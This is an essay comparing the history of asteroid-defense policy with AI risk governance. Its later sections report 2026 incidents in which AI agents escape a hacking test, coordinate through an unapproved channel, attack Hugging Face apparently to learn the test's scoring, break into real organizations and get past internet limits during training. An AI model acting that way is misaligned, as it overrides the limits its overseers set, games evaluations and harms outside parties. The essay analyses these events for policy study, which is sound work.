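Shoemaker and Morrison explained this in the opening session. Nobody asked a question, so they assumed they had made their point. The weapons scientists then gave talk after talk on shooting down 4-meter objects. For the larger asteroids, Teller suggested developing a bomb a million times more powerful than any in existence. In private, some of the weapons scientists were willing to consider other ideas.

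The organizers had kept reporters out, which made the press more suspicious. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Time's *Look Out* reported leaks to the press from participants who thought the Star Wars scientists were using asteroids as an excuse to revive their jobs. People also suspected astronomers of promoting the danger to get money for telescopes. Chapman, who was not building a telescope and had no funding to study the subject, asked the organizers to leave his name off the interception report.

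NASA distanced itself from the quarrel. It sent Congress short reports on both workshops, but printed few copies and issued no press releases. Chapman attributes this partly to the controversy around Teller and partly to the "giggle factor", people's tendency to laugh at the whole subject.

Morrison and Chapman took one side in the dispute, so their account of the other side calls for some caution. But Morrison also reprints two of Teller's speeches and credits Teller with changing his mind. By spring 1992 Teller had accepted that small objects were not a problem and that astronomers should survey the larger ones. In 1995 he called for half a dozen sets of telescopes and electronic detectors, costing not much more than $10 million in total.

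Teller never gave up wanting to test nuclear explosives on passing asteroids. At a 1993 meeting in Erice, Sicily, almost everyone else thought such tests could wait until a real threat appeared. After a heated argument, they agreed on a sentence beginning "Many of us believe", although nearly everyone except Teller held that view. Teller had changed his estimate of the danger to fit the evidence, but he still favored a remedy close to his life's work.

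In *Colliding Worlds*, the sociologist Felicity Mellor (2007) argues that astronomers told a story in which technology saves the Earth from asteroids, and that this drew them towards the weapons scientists and helped make war in space seem legitimate. The astronomers did keep meeting the weapons scientists, but they also opposed the nuclear tests, and no country has since put a weapon in space to stop asteroids.

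People with other aims also helped the search. Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who organized the Erice meeting, had worked on the Star Wars missile defense program, and he later helped astronomers get funding for some of their telescopes. NASA's search budget rose tenfold between 2009 and 2014 because the Obama administration now planned to send astronauts to an asteroid. Conway and colleagues show that the larger budget outlasted that plan.

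### Who would pay for a telescope

Governments have no industry they could charge for protection from asteroids, so they pay for it from taxes. One charity tried to fund some of this work from donations. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, started by a group that included former astronauts, announced a space telescope called Sentinel that would have searched for asteroids by their heat, as NASA's NEO Surveyor will. The foundation needed about $450 million and raised only a small part of it. NASA ended its agreement to support the project in 2015, after B612 had missed its deadlines, and the foundation later gave up on the telescope. Sentinel would have benefited everyone on Earth, whether or not they had donated, so each potential donor could leave the funding to others.

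Asteroid mining might one day give someone a financial stake in the hazard. Willoughby and McGuire (1995), in *Adroitly Avoiding Asteroids Clobber Coax Or Consume*, proposed mining threatening asteroids for their precious metals, which would make money by removing the danger. Hills (1992), a Los Alamos scientist, suggested in *Capturing Asteroids into Bound Orbits Around the Earth* using nuclear explosives to put asteroids 20 to 50 meters wide into orbit around the Earth, and promised a "massive early return" on a defense system. An asteroid at the top of that range could destroy a city. A company that kept such objects in orbit for profit would have a reason to play down the chance of one falling, which would make asteroid defense more like AI policy.

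### When the hazard is the product

AI companies make their money from the activity that creates the risk. Customers pay more for more capable models, and the most capable models are the ones people worry about. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic had $16.96 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report based on American coverage. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. OpenAI's revenue for those three months was about 240 times what NASA's asteroid search received in all of 2025.

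OpenAI also had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Investors cover such losses because they expect the business to keep growing. In November OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A long pause in development would probably hurt these investors more than it would hurt the owners of a steadily profitable company.

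An AI company keeps the profit from its models but bears only a tiny share of the danger, though nobody there would gain from a catastrophe, which might well kill them too. Suppose that releasing a new model adds a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a quarter of humanity, or about 2 billion people, which comes to 2 million expected deaths. If the company has 10,000 staff and owners, 2.5 of those expected deaths are among them, so a board that considered only its own people would be weighing billions of dollars in profit against 2.5 deaths.

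The company does not collect all the benefits either. Its customers may get cheaper software, and patients may get new drugs, so a board that considered only profit would undercount the good as well as the harm. But competition still pushes companies to hurry, because one that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't, while the world runs much the same risk. Even a company that would like everyone to slow down has a reason not to do so alone.

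Governments have the same problem with one another. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The White House subtitled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and in the same month the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government that expects military and economic power from AI has a stake in the activity it would have to regulate. Looking for asteroids gave no advantage to a rival country, and NASA could publish every orbit it found.

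### Lobbying and the 2026 midterms

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying the federal government. Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, and each figure was a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to about $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

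These are small sums for companies of this size. Anthropic spent about one dollar on lobbying for every 8,000 dollars of revenue. But spending is rising fast. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had already nearly tripled its lobbying spending, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Lobbying records list the subjects a company raised but not always which side it took. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, government oversight of AI safety, copyright, and protection from antitrust law for companies that share information. Anthropic's subjects included export controls and a bill to make data center developers pay their own electricity costs.

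Election spending shows more clearly what the donors want. Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, supported opposite policies in the November 2026 midterms. The figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and other AI safety advocates |
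| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. He suggests the committees held back because the public had turned against AI. In exit polls, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

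The two networks spent more than $20 million on a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The victory also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Two candidates who had written major AI laws, one in California and one in Colorado, won seats in Congress with help from Public First.

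Some of the industry's political money has little to do with regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Donors on that scale usually have several aims, so we can't tell from the total how much they care about AI rules.

The network that wanted stricter AI rules spent more in the election than the side opposed to regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. He has a better point about the effect of money, because a donor who wants a law passed has to win a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, while a donor who wants to block it can succeed at any one of these stages.

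### Companies that ask for rules

People inside AI companies have also asked for limits on their own industry. In July 2026 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

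The companies have also supported some laws. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have let the state sue developers over severe harm, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026.

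Skeptics suspect that established companies want rules that new competitors cannot afford. SB 53 does not fit this suspicion well, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But Anthropic didn't risk much by endorsing it, because the largest fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

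National rules are harder to interpret. The two election networks and their allies disagreed mainly over whether a federal law should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A company that asks Congress for a single national standard may want a stronger law or relief from stricter state ones. The request alone does not show which, so the content of the standard matters more.

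AI companies could also profit from an agreement to slow down. If the leading companies all delayed their next models, each would keep its rank and save on training costs, much as the members of a cartel profit by producing less. Antitrust law exists to prevent this, and OpenAI has lobbied for some protection from it. But companies that sincerely wanted to slow down for safety might need the same protection, so the terms of an agreement would be better evidence of their motives than the lobbying. An agreement that mainly restricted smaller rivals would be easy to explain as self-interest, while one that outside inspectors enforced and that restricted the leading companies most would be hard to explain that way.

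The employees' letter is better evidence of sincere concern than most corporate statements, because many staff own shares that would probably lose value if development slowed. The protest over Brockman's donations suggests that staff and management can want different things.

The AI companies are probably motivated by a mixture of sincere concern and self-interest, as Teller probably was. He seems to have been worried about asteroids and also fond of bombs. Amodei sells AI while warning about it, and some people who share his worry doubt that his warnings have changed what he does. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, a 58-year-old who fears AI could kill him before he is 65, classed an earlier essay by Amodei as a case for going faster.

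Outsiders settled the argument about 4-meter asteroids without access to the weapons laboratories because the evidence was in the sky, whereas much of the evidence about an AI model is inside the company that built it. Letting outside evaluators examine the model is therefore more useful than a general statement of concern, provided they can publish findings the company dislikes.

### If the asteroid could make people immortal

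If a superintelligence could cure aging, slowing AI down could hurt everyone who dies before it arrives, as well as companies and governments. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from this that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of the cases he models, he recommends developing superintelligence quickly and pausing only briefly before using it fully.

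The simplest version of his argument compares two life expectancies. Let m be the years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, M the years they can expect if it goes well, and p the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it gives people more years on average if

(1 − p) × M > m, or p < 1 − m/M

Suppose m is 40 years. If nobody aged and the yearly chance of dying stayed at about 1 in 1,400, the rate for a healthy young adult, M would be about 1,400 years. By the formula, any risk of extinction below 97 percent is then acceptable. Bostrom's fuller models give less weight to distant years and allow for safety research, but accepting a large risk is still often the better choice under them.

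The same formula makes no distinction between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 percent of people. By that measure, it would be worth killing 97 percent of humanity today so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years per person, which is more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous. Someone could accept such a gamble with their own life and still object to making it for billions of people who have not agreed.

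Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept far less risk. A reader commenting on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that this choice determines the answer in advance. Bostrom warns in the introduction that the paper leaves out other important factors. But governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so his assumption is closer to ordinary politics than it sounds.

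In Yudkowsky's parable, written in reply to Bostrom, people believe an asteroid will make them immortal. Deflecting it would require a spacecraft, as with any asteroid, but would also take eternal life from everyone who expected it. People who agreed on the chance of a deadly impact would therefore disagree about what to do, and the old and the sick would probably be the most eager to let it come. Anyone who measured its orbit carefully might make enemies. Tegmark's joke about an asteroid too valuable to deflect makes a similar point about money, but immortality is a more sympathetic reason than profit for letting an asteroid come.

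One objection to the parable is that nobody has any evidence that a rock can make people immortal. There is much more reason to expect medical progress from AI, although nobody has shown that it would end aging. But doubt about the benefit weakens Bostrom's argument less than one might expect, because the benefit is so large that even a small chance of it can outweigh a great deal of danger. Suppose that a successful superintelligence has only a 1 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40. The average if extinction is avoided is then about 54 years, and a 25 percent risk of extinction is still acceptable under the formula. The stronger objections concern who agreed to the gamble and whether future people count.

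The parable omits that people can delay building a superintelligence while they make it safer, whereas an asteroid's orbit sets its arrival date. Delay also has a downside, because about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is now 20 percent, waiting a year increases the average remaining lifespan of people alive today as long as it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. So even on Bostrom's terms, whether to hurry depends on how much safer another year of work would make the technology.

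## Events that prompted action: Shoemaker-Levy 9 and the AI incidents of 2026

A triggering event draws public and political attention to a risk and is followed by demands for action. The asteroid search is usually traced to one such event, the collision of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 with Jupiter in July 1994. Demands for action followed the collision, but much had happened before it, and NASA took almost four more years to commit itself publicly and find more money. AI may have had a triggering event in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. The asteroid record gives some idea of how much to expect from the AI incident.

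### Fourteen years before the comet

In the late 1960s, an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop the asteroid Icarus if it were heading for Earth and published the plan, but nothing came of it. In June 1980, a panel of outside advisers suggested that NASA investigate the danger. That year, Alvarez and colleagues also proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Chapman, who took part in much of what followed, knows of no evidence that the dinosaur work prompted the panel.

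NASA held a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. The participants compared the asteroid danger with other natural hazards, and discussed how to search for dangerous objects and how to destroy one. They wrote a 90-page draft report, but NASA never released it. Chapman later interviewed several of those involved and found that Gene Shoemaker, the chairman, had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Some people had suspected that NASA was nervous about a document that discussed nuclear explosives in space.

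By 1981 scientists had roughly the argument that Congress would hear in the 1990s, but for eight years it had no political effect. Even the organizers of a 1988 conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison on the present-day hazard, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the distant past. After an appeal, they let the two men put up a poster.

Politicians took notice after a near miss in 1989, which NASA exaggerated. A small asteroid, later named Asclepius, passed the Earth at a distance that was close only by astronomical standards. NASA said in a press release that it would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. This was wrong, because the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross the Earth's, but the story made headlines around the world. The main professional society of American aerospace engineers then lobbied Congress for a better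 search. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff, including Terry Dawson, who worked for George Brown, the chairman of the House science committee. In September 1990, the committee directed NASA to hold the workshops on finding and deflecting asteroids, in wording that Dawson had added at Brown's request.

Morrison's group proposed its telescope network in 1992, and the House held a hearing on both workshops in March 1993. NASA's witness described the modest searches already under way and in effect turned down the larger program. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, Morrison (2002) reminded the same committee that the subject had very little support elsewhere at the time. Paul Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, reported in early 1993 that only a quarter of the public had heard of the danger.

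People who had heard of the asteroid threat often found it funny. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists mocked him. By the start of 1994, supporters of a search had a plan with a cost estimate and the interest of one committee in Congress, but NASA was reluctant and most of the public either knew nothing about the threat or laughed at it.

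### The week Jupiter was hit

Carolyn and Gene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet in early 1993. It was orbiting Jupiter and had already broken into pieces. The Shoemakers later said NASA had given them no money that year, although the agency took credit for the discovery. Astronomers worked out the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994, which gave observers around the world about a year to prepare.

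Twenty-one pieces of the comet struck Jupiter one after another between 16 and 22 July, according to NASA's *Comet Fragment Slams into Jupiter*. The plumes rose 2,000 to 3,000 kilometers, according to IFLScience. Fragment G hit on 18 July, and the Hubble Space Telescope photographed the mark an hour and 45 minutes later. NASA's *Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 Impact Sites on Jupiter* (1994) describes a dark spot 2,500 kilometers wide, surrounded by a thin ring and then a thick one. The inner edge of the thick ring was 12,000 kilometers across, slightly less than the Earth's diameter of 12,700 kilometers. The marks lasted for months, and amateurs could see them with small telescopes. People also followed the collision on the World Wide Web, which was still new.

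IFLScience compares the energy of the whole series of impacts to that of 300 million atomic bombs. If each bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, the total is 4.5 million megatons. That agrees with the "millions of megatons" in the report by Shoemaker and colleagues and is about 60 times the energy of a 1-kilometer asteroid hitting the Earth.

The Shoemaker-Levy 9 impacts gave astronomers little reason to change their estimate of the danger to Earth because, as Chapman notes, Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often. But until then the evidence had consisted of old craters and a layer of clay, and anyone who wanted to doubt it could. After the impacts, millions of people had seen pictures of an Earth-sized dark mark on Jupiter.

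In July 1994, before the last pieces of the comet had hit Jupiter, the House science committee asked NASA to work with the Defense Department and other countries' space agencies to identify and catalog, within ten years, every comet and asteroid larger than 1 kilometer that crosses the Earth's orbit. The House committee could act this quickly because it had asked NASA in 1990 to study how such a search might be done, and already had the results. In August, NASA announced that Shoemaker would chair a committee to draw up the plan, which was due by 1 February 1995.

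### Four years from the comet to the money

Shoemaker was overcommitted again, and the plan arrived in June 1995, about four months late. It was a good plan and much cheaper than Morrison's network, at $24 million over five years. In August, thirteen months after the comet hit Jupiter, NASA passed it to Congress but recommended against starting the survey because money was short. By then Republicans controlled Congress. Chapman saw no real difference between the parties on asteroids, but Dawson had gone and Brown no longer ran the committee. Nobody held a hearing on the plan.

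NASA became more interested in asteroid and comet impacts mostly for reasons other than Shoemaker-Levy 9. Two bright comets, Hyakutake in 1996 and Hale-Bopp in 1997, drew attention to such objects. Scientists also announced that they might have found fossil life in a meteorite from Mars, and NASA's head, Dan Goldin, began to organize much of the agency's exploration around the theme of "Origins". At a meeting in Breckenridge, Colorado, in May 1997, managers and advisers added the theme of "Destiny", with an impact high on the list of things that might decide humanity's future. NASA then added to its space science plan the goal of finding 90 percent of the asteroids larger than 1 kilometer within ten years. Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, identifies this as the goal of the Shoemaker report.

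Little money came with it. NASA was spending between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year on searches, and some officials at NASA and the White House budget office apparently believed this would be enough. The Spacewatch telescope in Arizona, one of the main search programs, got only a quarter of its funding from NASA and most of the rest from private donors.

A false alarm followed on 11 March 1998, when the Minor Planet Center reported that the recently discovered asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. According to EarthSky's *20 years of tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018), the center meant only to ask other astronomers for more observations, but the news spread within hours. The asteroid was thought to be about a mile wide, and the astronomers called the chance of impact "small", which others took to mean more than one in a thousand. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet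 Propulsion Laboratory calculated the orbit more thoroughly and found an impact in 2028 essentially impossible. The correction came out the next day. Afterwards, the press trusted astronomers somewhat less.

NASA had already arranged a meeting on asteroid searches in Houston for 17 March, six days after the alarm. Attendees estimated that about $4 million a year might be enough to reach the goal, though in 20 years rather than 10. The film *Deep Impact*, in which a comet hits the Earth, opened in May, and *Armageddon*, with an asteroid the size of Texas, opened in July.

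On 21 May the House held its first hearing on asteroids in five years. A NASA summary, *Asteroids* (1998), records that the subcommittee chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, accused the agency of not "walking the talk". He said it could easily find $50 million for a project to send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms, but not a few million to look for asteroids. NASA's witness, Carl Pilcher, replied that the agency was committed to the 90 percent goal and had doubled the budget to $3 million. Gregory Canavan, a scientist at Los Alamos, thought the funding was still between a third and a half too low. Representative Ralph Hall asked whether it took a calamity for anyone to take something seriously. He and Rohrabacher then told each witness to write a two-page plan of action.

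In July NASA set up an office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to coordinate the search. The alarm and the films may have sped this up, but The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* (1998) reported on the day of the hearing that NASA was already considering proposals for such an office after the Houston meeting.

Later accounts attribute the 1998 goal to Congress. Landis and colleagues call it a directive, and EarthSky calls it a request. Chapman, writing in 1998, says NASA adopted the goal first and Congress then pressed the agency to pay for it. His order is probably right, since Pilcher told the hearing that the goal was already in NASA's plan.

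The comet did make a difference. Congress asked for a study before the comet and a survey after it, and the 1995 report gave NASA a cheap plan to adopt once it was willing. Landis and colleagues credit the comet with "significant impetus", and Chapman thinks the topic might have languished without it. Both accounts come from people who worked on the search, and they may give its most dramatic moment too much weight. Nobody funded the survey while the comet was in the news, and the budget grew only after a false alarm.

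### Chelyabinsk

The explosion over Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013 was, in theory, much more likely to prompt action, because it happened on Earth, over a city, and people filmed it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) compares its force to that of 30 atomic bombs and estimates that similar events occur every 30 to 40 years.

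The Chelyabinsk explosion explains at most part of the growth in NASA's asteroid search budget, which was ten times as large in 2014 as in 2009. The growth began in the 2011 budget year, and the budget had already reached $20.5 million in the year of the explosion. *NASA Asteroid Search Program Needs More Structure, Audit Finds* (2014) attributes its later doubling to $40 million to NASA's Asteroid Initiative, which needed small asteroids that a spacecraft could visit. NASA announced the initiative two months after the explosion, so Chelyabinsk may have helped NASA win support for it, but the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid was older.

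NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. Conway and colleagues say this "followed" Chelyabinsk and reflected growing concern about impacts. The 2014 audit is a more immediate cause. It found one official overseeing 64 grants and contracts without a strategic plan, and recommended a formal program, which NASA agreed to set up.

The Chelyabinsk explosion did not lead Congress to set a new search goal. The asteroid was about 18 meters wide, and the law required NASA to look for objects of 140 meters or more. Nobody had a costed plan for cataloging the millions of objects that small. A cheaper answer is to spot them shortly before they arrive and warn people to keep away from windows. The ATLAS telescopes can spot some of them in time, and the astronomer John Tonry had published the design in 2011, two years before the explosion.

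### What the comet supplied

The table sets the four events side by side.

| Event | People harmed | Plan ready at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asclepius passes the Earth, 1989 | None | No | Two workshops, held by early 1992 |
| Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter, 1994 | None | Yes, the 1992 report | A request for a ten-year survey, which NASA advised against starting |
| False alarm over 1997 XF11, 1998 | None | Yes, the 1995 report | A hearing within ten weeks, a budget of $3 million and a new office |
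| Chelyabinsk, 2013 | More than 1,000 injured | Only in part | A planetary defense office three years later, but no new search goal |

In each successful case, somebody had already written a plan with a price that a subcommittee could understand. Distance from the Earth does not explain the pattern, and neither does harm, since the only event that hurt anyone changed the search goal least.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when a recognized problem, a worked-out proposal and a favorable political moment come together, and that such moments are short. People who want a policy therefore prepare it in advance and wait. Morrison and Shoemaker did this, though as far as anyone knows they had not read Kingdon. In 1994 they had the problem and the proposal, but the political moment passed while Shoemaker was writing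 his report. All three came together in 1998.

The comet was also easy to agree about. Anyone with a small telescope could see that it had hit Jupiter. It hurt no one, so Congress could discuss asteroids without first deciding whom to blame. The same physics applies on Earth, so people could readily infer that a similar object would do similar damage here, though such impacts are far rarer.

### The break-ins of 2026

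In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July some of these agents got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which stores and distributes AI models and data for much of the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

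METR, which tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The known victims were companies, and published accounts describe damage to computer systems but no harm to people. The damage to Hugging Face did not stop Nvidia from confirming in early September that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion.

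Soon afterwards, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, the first in April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press later reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

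In 1994, astronomers could tell the public in advance when Shoemaker-Levy 9 would hit Jupiter. In the AI incidents of 2026, the public learned of Anthropic's first break-in about three months after it happened, and OpenAI took a week to recognize its own agents' work. Each account also came from the company responsible, except where the company let outsiders investigate.

### What companies and governments did

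The companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers, less than eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

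On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run, and by 25 September it had also paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. It said it would resume only with better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a few days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

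These pauses cost the companies real money and probably reduced the danger while they lasted. But OpenAI chose when to pause and what the pause covered, and it will choose when the pause ends.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the admission cannot have prompted it. President Trump said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. On 4 October he named Jay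 Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

The United States and China announced on 25 September that they would open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

| Response | Legal force | What existed before July 2026 |
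|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary | The companies' own safety rules, which OpenAI then said it would rewrite |
| FTC investigation | The commission can demand documents, but the inquiry sets no new rules | The commission's existing powers |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with no means of enforcement | Earlier voluntary promises by AI companies to the White House, in 2023 |
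| US–China channel | A political agreement | One round of official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Law | The whole law, passed in 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | The whole law, in final form by spring 2026 |

Both binding laws in the table are older than the break-ins, and the responses after July are mostly promises and inquiries. The break-ins may still have had an effect, because laws take longer to pass than accords take to sign. In 1994, too, a committee quickly made a request, but the money came years later.

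Congress already had a plan it could have used. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing their systems. But Shoemaker's plan required $24 million from Congress and nothing from anyone else, while the senators' bill would put a legal duty on some of the richest companies in the country. Unlike testing bills, the asteroid plan also had the advantage of an end point that everyone could define in advance.

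The events of 1995 are a reason to be cautious about everything in the table. Three months after the comet hit Jupiter, the asteroid search seemed to have secured support, and NASA had a committee working to a deadline under a famous chairman. Ten months later, the agency advised Congress not to go ahead with the search, and the staff member who had kept attention on the subject had left. AI legislation could also stall if its supporters in Congress leave or lose interest.

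### A small catastrophe or a security failure

The attack on Hugging Face was an actual event that in several ways looked like a small loss of control. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission and attacked a real target outside the test, and their own developer did not recognize them for a week.

A less worried reader can interpret the same facts differently. The agents hacked after OpenAI told them to, and the company had confined them poorly. They were trying to get information about a test and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake. OpenAI was able to contain them once it knew what was happening. On this view, the solution is better security, which companies already know how to buy.

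Both descriptions fit the evidence, and the dispute is about how the events scale up. Scientists can use physics to estimate, from the scar the comet left on Jupiter, what a smaller object would do to the Earth. There is no formula for estimating, from 700 agents breaking into a company, the chance that far more capable agents will permanently escape control. People who are worried expect the behavior to persist as agents become more capable, while skeptics expect containment to improve as well.

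Some of the disagreement can be tested. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported on experiments with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. In a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the protections were off, this is weak evidence of how the released model would behave. It is better evidence that the behavior in July was not a freak accident, since the institute reproduced it, and that a more capable model did it more often. If later models do it less often under the same conditions, the skeptics will have a good argument.

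The politics also differ when someone can be blamed for an accident. Nobody caused the comet, so it raised no question of legal liability. After the break-ins, people wanted to know what OpenAI and Anthropic had known and when. Blame can push a government to act more forcefully than it ever did about asteroids. It can also narrow attention to the conduct of two companies, which a fine or settlement would resolve without anyone dealing with the more general danger.

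### Whether near misses change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responds to disasters, including oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued for more than a decade about a single law on oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and Americans saw pictures of dying seabirds covered in oil. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill had an obvious culprit, and Congress passed a binding law despite the industry's power, so a bill can pass over an industry's opposition if the harm is visible and the bill is ready.

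The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant resembles the AI incidents more than Shoemaker-Levy 9 does. Part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. Opponents of nuclear power considered it a near-catastrophe, while supporters took it as evidence that the safety system worked. The government tightened its rules for reactors, but the accident did not resolve the disagreement.

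A near miss can even make people bolder. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had people decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who learned that earlier drives had come through unharmed were more willing to take the chance, although those successes had been partly luck. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that people tend to relax when they think of a hurricane that missed them as a disaster that did not happen, but are more likely to protect themselves when reminded how close it came to happening.

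This fits the asteroid cases fairly well. The pictures from Jupiter showed what an impact does, and nobody took comfort from the fact that it had missed the Earth. The AI break-ins can be read as either a warning or a reassurance, and the companies involved have an interest in the reassuring reading. OpenAI's decision to go ahead with GPT-6 Astra in September might be an example of the boldness that Dillon and Tinsley describe, or it might be a reasonable judgment that the new controls were good enough. The further incident on 20 September makes the second explanation harder to believe, though it involved a model in training, not the one on sale.

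Aviation has learned from near misses better than most industries, but it started only after a crash. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an instruction and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew misread the same kind of instruction and hit the hill, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the US government started a service that lets pilots and controllers report their mistakes in confidence, with some protection from punishment. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses.

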